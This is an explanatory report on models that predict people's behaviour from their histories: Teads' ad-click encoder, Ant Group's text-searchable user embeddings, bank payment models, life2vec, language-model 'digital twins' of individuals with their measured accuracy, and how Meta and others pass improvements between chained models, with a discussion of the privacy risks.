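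The model describes each event by the publisher whose page the person visited, the advertiser, and the type of interaction. The interaction may be seeing an advertisement, clicking on it, or going on to do what the advertiser wants, such as buying something. Suppose Teads has three events from Nadia's browser.

| Event | Time | Publisher | Advertiser | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday, 20:00 | Newspaper | Car maker | Saw the advertisement |
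| 2 | Wednesday, 20:00 | Running magazine | Sports shop | Saw the advertisement |
| 3 | Wednesday, 20:10 | Running magazine | Sports shop | Clicked |

These become nine tokens. The software adds a tenth at the start, and its final embedding summarises the whole history. The model accepts up to 16 events, or 49 tokens.

**Time.** Each token enters the model as the sum of three lists of numbers, one for the token itself, one for its position and one for its age. For an event that happened Δ*t* seconds before the latest one, each entry *d* of the age list is

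*α*_d · ln(Δ*t*/60 + 1) + *β*_d

where training sets *α*_d and *β*_d. For Nadia's three events, the logarithm is 7.97, 2.40 and 0. If *α*_d is 0.5 and *β*_d is 0.1, the entries are 4.08, 1.30 and 0.10. The logarithm makes recent differences count for more. A delay of ten minutes raises it by 2.40, whereas going from one day to two raises it by only 0.69.

**Masked tokens.** Before training on clicks, the model goes through *pre-training*, which needs no labels. The program cuts each history at a random point into a past and a future. Suppose it cuts Nadia's history after the second event. The same Transformer, the encoder, processes the two parts separately, and the delays start afresh in each. The program hides 30% of the tokens, and the encoder must predict them from the rest. The penalty for a hidden token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct token.

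Suppose the program hides "newspaper" and the second event's "sports shop" in Nadia's past, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.2 and 0.5. The penalties are 1.61 and 0.69, which average 1.15. In her future, the program hides "clicked". The model gives it a probability of 0.1, so the penalty is 2.30. Training reduces such penalties across all the histories.

**Matching a past with its future.** The second part of pre-training teaches the encoder to give a person's past and future similar embeddings. Let *a* be the embedding of Nadia's past and *b* that of her future. The *contrastive loss* is

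ℓ = −ln [ exp(*s*(*a*, *b*)/*τ*) / Σₓ exp(*s*(*a*, *x*)/*τ*) ]

Here *s* is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for two embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. The sum runs over Nadia's own future and the pasts and futures of everyone else in the batch. Teads uses batches of 1,024 histories, so there are 2,046 wrong candidates for each right one.

If Carl is the only other person, the two wrong candidates are his past and his future. Suppose Nadia's past has a similarity of 0.80 to her own future, 0.70 to Carl's past and 0.74 to Carl's future. Dividing these by the constant *τ*, which is 0.04, gives exponents of 20, 17.5 and 18.5. Her own future gets 77% of the total, and the loss is −ln 0.77 = 0.27. The small value of *τ* magnifies slight differences in similarity. If *τ* were 1, her own future would get only 35%.

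This is the standard form of the loss, which Vernier and colleagues cite, but the formula they print omits the correct candidate from the sum in the denominator. That would make the loss −1.19 here. Both versions train the encoder to move Nadia's past closer to her future and further from Carl's data.

The program also calculates the loss from future to past and averages the two losses. If this second loss is also 0.27, Nadia's total is 1.15 + 2.30 + 0.27 = 3.72.

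**Clicks.** In the last stage, called *fine-tuning*, the encoder processes a person's whole history up to the moment when an advertisement appeared. The label is 1 if the person clicked on it and 0 if not. As in the shop's model, a logistic regression converts a weighted sum, *w*·*c* + *b*, into a probability, but the inputs are now the entries of the summary embedding *c*. Suppose Nadia's embedding is (0.9, 0.2), the weights *w* are (1.5, −0.5) and the starting value *b* is −5. The sum is 1.35 − 0.10 − 5 = −3.75, so the probability is about 2.3%. Training now adjusts the weights and the encoder together. When Teads uses the system in practice, it discards the logistic regression and passes the embedding to its existing click model, which also has details of the page and the advertisement.

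### How much the Teads history adds

The embeddings alone predicted clicks with an AUC of 0.720 on later data, compared with 0.715 for the same encoder without pre-training. Vernier and colleagues also compared each model with a baseline that always predicts the overall click rate. The average penalty −ln *p* was 5.5% lower than the baseline's with pre-training and 4.7% lower without it. Pre-training helped, but most of the uncertainty about whether a person would click remained.

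Adding the embeddings to the existing click model improved the same measure by 1.35% in relative terms. The gain was 1.62% where the sequence had at least two events, and 0.99% where it held only the current event and no history. Much of the benefit therefore can't come from personal histories. The encoder has presumably also learned which publishers and advertisers go well together. In a seven-day test on live traffic, people in the group with the new model clicked 2.13% more often.

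Claude Opus 4.7, a language model, designed part of the training recipe by proposing changes from a catalogue of about 150, which the researchers' software tested over 100 rounds. The final encoder was much better at filling in gaps in histories, with a pre-training loss 25% lower than the original's, but the improvement it brought to the click model rose only from 1.07% to 1.35%.

### Finding people by typing a description

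Ant Group, which runs the Chinese payment app Alipay, also trains an encoder to match people's pasts with their futures, but it describes the futures in words. Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Densing Law for User Representation Learning at Billion-Scale Capacity*, set out how this works:

1. The program splits a person's history at a certain date.
2. A Transformer turns the records before that date into an embedding of the person.
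3. A template turns records after that date into a sentence, such as "The user purchased running shoes amounting more than 100 dollars". A language model turns the sentence into an embedding of the same length.
4. A contrastive loss moves the person's embedding closer to the sentence about their own future and further from sentences about other people's.

After training, people and sentences have embeddings in the same space, so staff can search for people as they would search for documents. They type a description of the customers they want, and the system converts it into an embedding. It then selects everyone whose similarity to that embedding exceeds a threshold, typically 0.5. Suppose "people who buy running gear" has the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Nadia, at (0.9, 0.2), has a similarity of 0.91 and is selected, while a customer at (−0.5, 0.9) has a similarity of 0.14 and is not. Because the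 encoder learned to match people's past behaviour with descriptions of what they did next, the search can return people who have never bought running gear but whose payments resemble the earlier payments of people who went on to buy it.

If staff can't describe the target group, they can supply a few example customers. The system then adds adjustable tokens to the query and tunes them until the query's embedding is close to the examples' embeddings.

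Dou and colleagues tested the embeddings on tasks from marketing, risk control and other areas. In classification tests on payment data, their best version had an average AUC of 0.764. They give no comparable figure for its text search, saying that all the tasks had shown similar trends. It is therefore unclear how many of the people on such a list fit the description.

A related Ant Group model, described in *Instruction-aware User Embedding via Synergistic Language and Representation Modeling* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), changes a person's embedding to suit the question. A language model receives the person's payments, searches and app use together with an instruction. "Identify this user's preferred dining categories" produces a different embedding from "Estimate next month's food delivery spend". To train the model, the researchers had a language model write questions and answers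 about users based on those users' records, some about lasting preferences and others about future spending.

### Compressing histories into codes

Payment histories are repetitive. Someone who takes the same train and buys the same lunch every day produces many records but little new information. Dou and colleagues therefore compress each history into a short series of codes before it reaches the encoder. Their method, *residual quantisation*, approximates an embedding, then corrects the error in smaller and smaller steps.

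The embedding (0.9, 0.2) can be encoded with two small codebooks. In the first codebook, code 1 is (0, 1) and code 2 is (1, 0). Code 2 is nearer to the embedding, and subtracting it leaves a remainder of (−0.1, 0.2). In the second codebook, code 1 is (−0.1, 0.1) and code 2 is (0.1, −0.1). Code 1 is nearer to the remainder, so the system stores "2, 1", which stands for (1, 0) + (−0.1, 0.1) = (0.9, 0.1), close to the original. With four codebooks of 256 entries each, four small whole numbers could describe any of more than four billion different embeddings.

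The early codes tend to capture broad patterns, such as regular transport payments, and the later ones finer details, such as preferred shops. Dou and colleagues also let the number of codes vary. Their system adds another code if the remainder is large or the choice of codes so far was uncertain, and stops early for routine periods. This version used 63% of the coding capacity of a fixed-length one and raised the average AUC from 0.746 to 0.764.

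### Models of payments

Banks and card networks have adopted similar models because payments are plentiful and closely tied to outcomes they care about, such as fraud and unpaid loans. Visa's model is unusual in that its makers report how often its predictions are right. Yeh and colleagues took about six billion payments by 30 million cardholders, trained the model on the first 24 months and tested it on the last of the 26. It predicted these details of a card's next payment:

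| Detail | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Country | 56.3% |
| Type of business | 43.4% |
| City | 18.9% |
| Merchant | 14.2% |

Visa's network includes more than 150 million merchants, so 14.2% is far better than guessing, even though the researchers grouped rare merchants together. But many people go back to the same supermarket or café, so a rule that always named the merchant a card had used most often might also do fairly well. Yeh and colleagues compared the model only with other neural networks, not with such a rule. The same model was more than twice as good as Visa's existing system at detecting abnormal payments, on an internal measure that the company does not disclose.

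Nubank's model predicts which customers will be 65 days late with a payment six months later. On a sample of 10 million records, Braithwaite and colleagues compared a model that used both payment sequences and hand-made features with models that used only one. The AUC was 0.96% lower with hand-made features alone and 2.83% lower with payment sequences alone. The sequences did not match the hand-made features, but they also contained less information, because the hand-made features included scores from credit agencies. With all the training data, the combined model's AUC was 1.25% higher than that of Nubank's previous system. An AUC of 0.80, for example, would rise to 0.81. Nubank now uses the combined model for credit decisions about more than 100 million people.

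Revolut, a British digital bank, trained its model on a wider range of behaviour. In *PRAGMA*, Ostroukhov, Mikhailov and colleagues (2026) used 24 billion events from 26 million users, including payments, movements through the app, trades and messages from the bank. As at Teads, the model receives the time since each event on a logarithmic scale. It also receives the hour, weekday and day of the month, because wages and rent follow the calendar. During pre-training, the model learns to recover data that have been hidden, which can be details, whole events or every value of a certain kind.

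The researchers report results only in relation to Revolut's earlier models. For fraud, the largest version had 64.7% higher recall and 16.7% higher precision. For credit, the AUC rose by 12.4%, and a measure that averages precision over different levels of recall rose by 130.2%. When few borrowers default, the 130.2% rise could mean an increase from 0.05 to 0.115. For predicting which customers would be profitable, the gain was only about 2%. Adding fixed facts about customers, such as their subscription and how long they had been with the bank, raised the smallest version's recall for fraud by 85.6%.

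Two more such models appeared in November 2026. Ant International's model combines payment sequences, ordinary features and a network of connections. It cut the loss rate by 37.88% compared with the previous system in a four-month test on live payments, according to *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (2026). JPMorgan's single model for several tasks improved card fraud detection by up to 85.5% and predictions about retrying failed payments by 22.8%, according to PYMNTS's *JPMorgan Builds One AI Model to Catch 85% More Fraud* (2026). These relative gains are good evidence that sequence models work better than the systems they replace, but they don't measure how often a flagged customer has done anything wrong.

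### Whole lives as sequences

The method also works for less frequent events, such as a new job or a hospital visit. *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues, 2023) applied it to Danish national registers from 2008 to 2015. Its model, life2vec, represents each record as a short artificial sentence. A salary payment, for example, becomes tokens for the job, the industry, the municipality and the income, which the researchers divided into 100 levels. Each record also includes the date and the person's age.

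In pre-training, the model learned to fill in hidden tokens and to recognise whether events were in the right order. In doing so, it learned a good deal about what the tokens meant. Although the 100 income tokens were not labelled as a scale, their embeddings ended up in the correct order, with the 59th level between the 58th and the 60th.

The researchers then trained the model to predict who would die within four years of the start of 2016. They chose people from their thirties to their mid-fifties, whose deaths are hard to foresee. Life2vec scored 0.41 on a corrected version of the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. If half the people in a test had died and the model made as many errors about the dead as about the living, this score would mean that about 70% of its predictions were correct. It did 11% better than the other methods,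 which included life tables and recurrent networks. Its clearest failures were understandable. Of the five people who died despite the most reassuring records, two had accidents, and the others died of a brain tumour, cervical cancer and a heart attack.

Life2vec could also predict personality to some extent. Savcisens and colleagues trained it to predict how 9,794 people had answered four questions about extraversion, such as whether they often speak on behalf of a group. It did better than a recurrent network on all four, though the difference was statistically significant for only two. The recurrent network also had some predictive power, so life2vec's performance was partly due to the unusually detailed data.

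The researchers stress that life2vec is a prototype. The rules under which they got the data forbid using the model for profiling or for automated decisions about individuals.

### Predicting actions without naming traits

Unlike a trait-inference model, a model like the one at Teads never has to output a statement such as "female, 35, runner". Its vocabulary contains only publishers, advertisers and types of interaction. This can reasonably be considered less intrusive, because nobody at Teads learns Nadia's age or politics by looking at the embedding. The company also has no list of traits to sell or leak, and no mistaken label that could be passed to another company. When choosing an advertisement, Teads uses at most 16 of her events, and it deletes each event after seven days.

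An embedding can contain a trait without naming it. Methods that predict payments can also predict traits once someone supplies labels. Braithwaite and colleagues used theirs to estimate income and improved on Nubank's earlier model by 7.5%. At Tencent, *KuaFu* (Hui, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compresses what people click, view and read so that a language model can answer questions about them. It scored 87.6 for occupation and 78.0 for stage of life, slightly more than Tencent's existing model. Extracting a trait takes little work. Ostroukhov and colleagues note that fitting a simple model to their embeddings usually takes a couple of minutes, and staff at Alipay can search for a trait by typing its name.

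Some predicted actions are also as sensitive as any trait. Predicting that Nadia will soon buy a pregnancy test reveals much the same thing as labelling her "pregnant", and predicting that she will miss a payment in six months is a statement about her finances.

Contrastive training adds a privacy risk, because matching a person's past with their future among a thousand other people is a form of re-identification. The final Teads encoder had a contrastive loss of 1.64, which corresponds to a typical probability of 16% to 19% for the right match, depending on which version of the formula the researchers used. Guessing would give 0.05%. The two halves of a history are easier to match than records from different devices, because they often come from the same week and the same few websites. Even so, an encoder trained this way could help link Nadia's anonymous browsing sessions.

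An unnamed trait is also harder to dispute. If a profile wrongly lists Nadia as 54, she can ask the company to correct it, but she can't tell whether the third number in an embedding is wrong. Anyone with access to the embeddings and some labelled examples could also work out which traits they encode, so the strongest reason to consider the Teads system less intrusive is that it keeps so little of her history.

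## Simulating a particular person with a language model

A sequence model such as Visa's or Teads's can predict only the kinds of event in its training data. A *digital twin*, a language model meant to answer as a particular real person would, doesn't have this limit, so the sports shop could ask a twin of Nadia about a shoe that nobody has made yet. The twin will almost always give an answer, usually one that sounds plausible, but the shop can find out whether Nadia would give the same answer only by asking her.

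### How to build a twin

The simplest way to build a twin is to put a person's data into a prompt. The example prompt in *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) first instructs the model to simulate a study participant and predict how they will rate a new message. The program then adds the participant's details and up to seven messages they have already rated. The model must compare the new message with these and stay faithful to the earlier ratings. To simulate someone else, the program only has to swap in another person's data.

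The data can also be interviews, survey answers or online posts. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) describes twins of customers based on their own reviews. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built twins from answers to a long-running German survey, and they were about as accurate as published twins built from data collected for the purpose. The paper concludes that any company with a varied record of its customers' responses could build twins, although the German survey had no comparable questions about brands or purchases.

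Another way to simulate a person is to fine-tune a model on people's answers. One person rarely gives enough answers for this, so researchers may train a single model on many people's answers and still put each person's data into the prompt.

### A population or one person

Many simulations are meant to reproduce a population rather than any particular person. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes one that uses no interviews or individual training records. Its score is the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers. On opinion surveys, this distance was 0.061, so about 6% of the simulated people would have to change their answers for the two distributions to match.

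A simulation can reproduce a group's opinions well but predict its individual members' answers badly, or the reverse. If 500 of a town's 1,000 residents want a new running track, a program that assigns "yes" to 500 residents at random reproduces the town's split exactly but gives the correct answer for only about half of the residents. If 900 want the track, twins that all answer "yes" are correct for 90% of the residents, but the simulated town has no opponents. To test twins of individuals, researchers therefore have to compare each twin's answers with those of the person it simulates.

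### Twins of 1,052 interviewed people

The best-known test of this kind is *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). An AI interviewer spoke to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. It asked about their life stories and their views on social issues, and improvised follow-up questions. The participants then answered 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans' attitudes and circumstances. They also filled in a personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five psychology experiments. Two weeks later, they repeated everything except the interview.

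The researchers created each twin by putting the whole interview transcript into GPT-4o's prompt. On the survey questions, the twins chose the participant's own answer 68.9% of the time, compared with 27.0% for random guessing. The participants themselves repeated their first answer 81.3% of the time. Dividing 68.9 by 81.3 gives the study's main result, a *normalised accuracy* of 0.85.

### Why the score allows for inconsistency

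Any measure of a twin's accuracy has to allow for people's inconsistency. If Nadia says in June that most people can be trusted and in July that they can't, a single prediction can't match both answers. Consistency also varies between people, so a twin that is right 60% of the time has done well if the person repeats 65% of their answers when asked again, but less well if they repeat 95%.

A normalised accuracy of 0.85 corresponds here to the twin being right on about 122 of the 177 questions, or 69%. Even random guessing would score 0.33, and twins given only a participant's age, gender, race and political ideology scored 0.71.

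Normalised accuracy can also exceed 1.0. If Nadia answers "yes" to a question on 80% of days and "no" on the rest, her answers on any two days will agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). A twin that always answers "yes" will match her 80% of the time, so its normalised accuracy will be 0.80 / 0.68, or about 1.18.

### What the interviews added

In November 2026, Park and colleagues released a revised version of the study that used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They also removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to interview questions.

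| Source of the answer | Matches the participant's first answer |
|---|---|
| Twin with demographic details | 60.4% |
| Twin with the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin with the interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

When the researchers asked a question, they always removed it from the survey answers in the prompt. The richest data closed 65% of the gap between demographic twins and the participants' own consistency. This figure is more useful than normalised accuracy because it excludes what demographic details alone can achieve.

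The interviews directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and gave the model enough information to infer the answer to about four more in ten. For example, someone who mentions studying full-time probably has no supervisor at work. Most of the benefit came from a small amount of conversation. When the researchers removed a random 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

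The extra data did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which participants decided how much money to share with others or entrust to them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 for predictions from demographic details and 0.29 for those from interviews and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone would have given an error of 0.28. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture people's values without showing how they act on them when money or reputation is at stake. The games were the study's main test of behaviour with real stakes, so the study's good results mostly concern what people say about themselves.

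The researchers also fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B, on the participants' answers. Its error in the games was only 0.24, but it achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

### The Columbia study

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), a team based mainly at Columbia University, obtained much less encouraging results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of over 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions about their background, personality, cognitive abilities and economic preferences. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), the paper that introduced the dataset, built twins from most of these answers and tested them on the rest. The twins were 71.7% accurate, or about 88% of the participants' own consistency, and reproduced about half of the behavioural effects tested, according to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*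 (2026). But that first test did not compare the twins with simpler ones based only on demographic details.

Peng and colleagues made this comparison in 19 new studies on subjects such as hiring algorithms, luxury goods and misinformation. They invited the same people back, and 1,784 took part. They had registered 164 outcomes in advance, such as a person's willingness to share a particular article. They then gave the twins the same questions. Each twin was GPT-4.1 with about 128,000 characters of the person's earlier answers in its prompt.

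The researchers measured the accuracy of each answer by dividing the gap between the twin's answer and the person's by the range of the scale, then subtracting the result from 1. On a scale from 1 to 7, a twin that answers 6 when the person answered 5 scores 1 − 1/6 = 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's for each outcome.

| Data in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation |
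|---|---|---|
| All earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic details | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The difference in accuracy between the first two rows, about a hundredth of a point on a seven-point scale, is small enough to be due to chance. The full record raised the correlation to 0.197, but that accounts for only about 4% of the differences between people, compared with 2% for demographic details.

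More data improved the correlation but not the accuracy, and an example from Peng and colleagues shows how this can happen. Two people with similar demographics rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Demographic twins might answer 3 for both. Twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5, which correctly shows who feels less in control but is still one point off in each case. The correlation matters more to a company that only wants to contact the most interested customers, because it needs a good ranking.

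The twins' group averages were not very accurate either. For a typical outcome, their average was 0.35 standard deviations from the people's, an error comparable to surveying only about ten people. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall. The best version used GPT-4.1 with the randomness of its answers set to zero, which raised the correlation to 0.232.

### Five distortions

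Peng and colleagues then described five patterns in the errors. The first, *insufficient individuation*, means that the twins were too similar to one another. Their answers varied less than people's for 154 of the 164 outcomes. When all answers were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, those of twins with the full record differed on average by 0.175 from those of the same model without personal data, and by 0.252 from those of the people they represented. Part of the second gap would remain even for an excellent twin, because people's answers also depend on unpredictable moods and slips.

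The second distortion is *stereotyping*. The average difference between twins with the full record and twins with only demographic details was just 0.132. Even with hundreds of answers about Nadia, her twin would therefore give fairly similar answers to one based only on her sex, age, education and politics.

The twins also showed *representation bias*, which means they simulated some groups better than others. They were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate political views and religious habits.

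The twins also had *ideological biases*. They were more likely than their human counterparts to believe that people are fair and can be trusted, and more willing to pay taxes for better healthcare. They were more accepting of hiring by algorithm and found targeted advertising less intrusive. A company that uses twins to find out how its customers feel about profiling could therefore underestimate their objections.

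The fifth distortion is *hyper-rationality*. The twins tended to answer factual questions correctly and to choose the option that careful reasoning would recommend, even when the person had not. In a new experiment, they did not reproduce the *default effect*, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. They showed it strongly in a well-known version of the experiment, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of that version. Success on a famous experiment is therefore weak evidence that a twin will behave like its human counterpart in a new situation.

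### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Much of the contrast between 0.85 and 0.20 comes from the choice of measure. In their first test, the Twin-2K-500 twins matched people's answers about 88% as well as people matched their own earlier answers, slightly better than the interview-based twins. Largely the same kind of twin then had a correlation of only 0.20 in the Columbia study.

The two teams also calculate correlations differently. Park and colleagues compare the pattern of answers within one person, such as that person's scores on five personality traits, while Peng and colleagues compare different people's answers to the same question. Most people describe themselves as more agreeable than neurotic, so a model that gives everyone the same typical profile will get a high correlation by the first method but not by the second. In the revised interview study, demographic twins had a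 correlation of 0.73 for personality, although their average error was no smaller than if they had predicted the average scores for everyone.

The measures don't fully explain why personal data raised the share of correct survey answers by 12 percentage points in the revised interview study but barely affected accuracy in the Columbia one. A better model is probably not the main reason for the difference, because the interviews had already helped considerably with GPT-4o. *AI-Assisted Variance Reduction in Randomized Experiments* (2026) gave a newer model, GPT-5.4, the full Columbia records and asked it to predict the results of two experiments on default options, but the model's estimates of the effects were still substantially biased.

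A more likely explanation is how closely the personal data relate to the new questions. The interviews covered work, family and social issues, also major topics in the General Social Survey. Many of the Columbia questions were about unfamiliar material, such as a particular article or job. The economic games were also far removed from the interview topics, and the interviews did not help there. Park and colleagues advise against interviewing someone about fashion to predict their exercise habits.

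They also tested their own twins for the Columbia distortions. Twins given only demographic details agreed with a generic simulation 75% of the time and with the person 61% of the time. When interview and survey answers were added, the twins agreed with the generic simulation 64% of the time and with the person 73% of the time. The richer data reduced seven of the eight measured distortions by about half, but did not reduce the eighth, hyper-rationality. In the psychology experiments, the twins still exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 4.9. These results show that personal data can make twins more individual, but not that the data do so for questions like those in the Columbia study.

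Three of the interview study's researchers cofounded Simile, which sells simulations of human behaviour and has raised $100 million. A fourth holds shares in the company. The researchers designed the study and collected the data before Simile was founded, but made the revisions afterwards.

### Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments

Ordinary language models learn mainly from what people write, which may be why they are poor at predicting imperfect choices. Marcel Binz and colleagues tried to correct this with Centaur, published in 2025. They fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 70B on Psych-101, a collection of over 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. They wrote out each experiment as text. If a participant chose repeatedly between two slot machines, for example, the text listed each choice and what the machine paid, and the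 model learned to predict the next choice.

*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reports that Centaur predicts the choices of people who were not in its training data and improves predictions for new experiments. Centaur learned how people in general behave in experiments, so researchers have to add data about a particular person to make it that person's digital twin. Peng and colleagues tried this with the Twin-2K-500 records and got worse results than with GPT-4.1. They suggest the cause may be the weaker Llama model on which Centaur is built, the format of their prompts or the unfamiliar questions, so the result doesn't rule out the general approach.

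### Commercial twins

Banks including JPMorgan and U.S. Bank already use simulated customers to test products, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Replace Real Customers With AI Clones for Product Testing* (2026). At the British bank NatWest, Iglesias, Batra and colleagues built digital twins of customers from real transactions and conversations and had them talk to a customer service chatbot (*Large-Scale ChatBot Validation Through Customer Digital Twin Simulations*, 2026). This use requires less accuracy about individuals, because an angry simulated customer can expose a fault in the chatbot even if the real customer would have stayed calm.

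Other products depend on accurate predictions about the individual. On 12 November 2026, the New York start-up millionways introduced Thorsten-4, which it calls a "Large Psychology Model". Customers supply interview transcripts, emails or chats, and the system assesses the person on 50 traits and simulates how they might respond in different situations, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Can AI predict human behaviour?* (2026). The company sells it for uses including recruitment, sales and finance.

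Millionways reports "90% predictive accuracy" and says it checked the model's output against established psychological assessments and participants' later behaviour. These are very different tests, because a model could closely match someone's score on a personality questionnaire and still be bad at predicting what they will do at work. The figure also means little without knowing which behaviour the model predicted and how common it was. If 90% of people behave the same way, a program that always predicts that behaviour will be 90% accurate. MoveTheNeedle.news points out that the company would have to define the behaviour in advance, test the model on new people and publish its errors to prove its case.

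A bank's trial on about 330,000 customers provides better evidence, because it measured what customers did. Researchers from the consultancy Oliver Wyman and Columbia Business School described it in a September 2026 working paper, summarised in *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing* (Nordqvist, 2026). The bank's existing models helped to select customers for two offers, a credit card and moving their salary payments to the bank. One group received the bank's usual messages, while the other received messages whose presentation of the offer was chosen with the help of twins based on account and spending data.

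Customers in the group with twins were 6% more likely to take the credit card and 25% more likely to transfer their salary. These increases are relative, so if 2% had taken the card with the usual messages, a 6% increase would bring the share to 2.12%. The credit card result was only marginally significant, so it could plausibly be due to chance. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs the first 12 of the paper's authors.

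Even the larger increase may not be due to the twins. Customers in that group also received more varied messages, and variety alone might have attracted more of them. To separate the two effects, the bank would have needed a third group that received equally varied messages chosen at random.

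## How one model's output becomes another model's input

The bank that tested digital twins for marketing used several models in sequence, some to select customers and others to choose how to present the offer. In such a *chain of models*, one model's output serves as an input, a label or a training signal for another. Lesaja and Palmer draw a broad conclusion from arrangements of this kind. Their argument runs:

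1. A model becomes more accurate when it has more data to learn from.
2. A model's inputs can be the outputs of other models.
3. Models therefore form "self-reinforcing constellations of machine learning".

More data usually help, though with diminishing returns, and chains of models are common in large advertising systems. Whether these chains are "self-reinforcing" is harder to assess because the term can mean several things. It could mean that a chain predicts more accurately than a single model, that it covers more people, or that an improvement in one model returns to that model and produces another. Chains clearly cover more people. They also improve accuracy somewhat, but the gains shrink from one model to the next where engineers have measured them.

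### Five kinds of link

| Link | What one model passes on | Example at the sports shop |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction as a feature | A number or category for each person | The purchase model uses an age that another model estimated |
| Shared embedding | The embedding of each person | One embedding of Nadia serves a purchase model and a returns model |
| Machine-made label | Answers for another model to learn | Software guesses callers' ages from their voices, and a second model learns to predict these ages from transcripts |
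| Distillation | A large model's probabilities for the training examples | A small, fast model learns to reproduce a large model's purchase probabilities |
| Lookalike audience | A ranking of people by their resemblance to a seed list | A platform finds users who resemble the shop's past buyers |

When the second model uses features or embeddings from the first, engineers have to run the first model for every new person. With machine-made labels and distillation, they need the first model only during training. They can then switch it off, but the second model will keep any mistakes it learned from the first.

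In distillation, the large model is the *teacher* and the small one the *student*. Suppose the teacher gave Nadia a 0.30 probability of clicking on an advertisement for shoes and Carl 0.01, and neither clicked. Both have the label 0, but the teacher's probabilities preserve the difference between them. Training usually penalises the student for departing from the real label and from the teacher's probability. If both penalties count equally, the best prediction for Nadia is 0.15, halfway between 0 and 0.30.

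### One large model and hundreds of small ones

Meta's advertising system has to choose among thousands of advertisements within milliseconds, which is too little time to run a very large model on each one. In November 2025, Meta described how it uses a large model, the Generative Ads Recommendation Model (GEM), to improve the hundreds of smaller models that make the predictions. GEM learns from people's activity and their responses to advertisements, and what it learns is transferred to the smaller models through distillation, embeddings and shared parameters. Some of the smaller models learn directly from GEM, while others learn from intermediate models that are trained by GEM and specialise in one area. As a result, people's responses to video advertisements on Instagram can improve predictions for the Facebook feed.

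A related design, which Meta explained in August 2026, divides the work between two models. An offline user model processes thousands of a person's clicks, views and purchases and stores the result as an embedding. When Nadia opens the app, a smaller online model retrieves her embedding and combines it with her latest actions and the details of each advertisement. *LLaTTE* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper on this design, reports that the offline model uses more than 45 times as much computation on the history as the online model, and that the embedding consists of 2,048 numbers. The system updates the embedding mainly after a purchase or a similarly valuable action, so it may be out of date when the online model uses it.

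Xiong and colleagues measured how much of an improvement in the offline model carries over to the online model. They used *normalised entropy*, which is the average penalty −ln *p* divided by that of a baseline that always predicts the overall rate. Lower values are better. A better offline model lowered offline normalised entropy by 0.14% and online normalised entropy by 0.07%, a *transfer ratio* of about 50%. Another offline model, with a shorter history and more layers, gave almost the same result. Meta considers a reduction of even 0.02% enough to affect its revenue.

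Xiong and colleagues regard 50% as high, because such links typically pass on only 25% to 30%. The small model can't use everything in the embedding, the embedding is partly out of date, and 2,048 numbers can't hold every detail of a long history. The offline model also has to summarise the history without knowing which advertisement comes next. Nadia's camping trips matter much more for a tent advertisement than for a bank account advertisement, but the same embedding is used for both.

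If every link passed on half of an improvement, a gain of 0.14% would shrink to 0.07% after one link, 0.035% after two and 0.0175% after three, which is less than Meta considers meaningful. This design is therefore useful mainly because one improvement can help hundreds of models a little.

Distillation has a similar problem. Zheng, Jiang and colleagues found in *LoopFM* (2026) that as Meta's teacher models grow, a smaller share of their improvement reaches the student models. They suspect this is because the teacher passes on only one probability per example. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, reports in *Rec-Distill* (2026) that its students recovered just over 60% of the teacher's gains in the best case.

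Zheng and colleagues therefore passed more information from the teacher to the student. Their system saves a compressed copy of the teacher's internal numbers whenever the teacher processes an advertisement that Nadia has seen. The student later receives a sequence of these copies, for example the latest 200, as an additional input. This roughly doubled the transfer ratio.

### Reusing an embedding for another task

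The Teads encoder provides a cleaner test of whether an embedding is useful beyond its original purpose. Vernier and colleagues trained the encoder to predict clicks. Without training it further, they then gave its embeddings to a model that predicts whether Teads will win an auction for advertising space. That model's *relative information gain* (1 minus the normalised entropy) rose by 1.197% in relative terms, so a score of 0.300 would become about 0.304.

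This improvement is small, but it is almost as large as the 1.354% improvement in the click model for which Teads had built the encoder. This may be because competing advertisers also bid according to people's browsing histories, so a history that helps to predict Nadia's clicks also helps to predict the price of reaching her. The receiving model needs some training of its own to use the embeddings. In the click model, the embeddings made no meaningful improvement until Teads passed them through a small additional network with at least two non-linear layers.

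Other companies have found similar benefits. *LFM4Ads*, a large model for the Chinese messaging app Weixin, supplies embeddings to models for several advertising tasks. *LFM4Ads* (2025) reports that, in live tests in one part of the app, sales rose by 0.42% when the click model used these embeddings and by 2.53% when the purchase model did.

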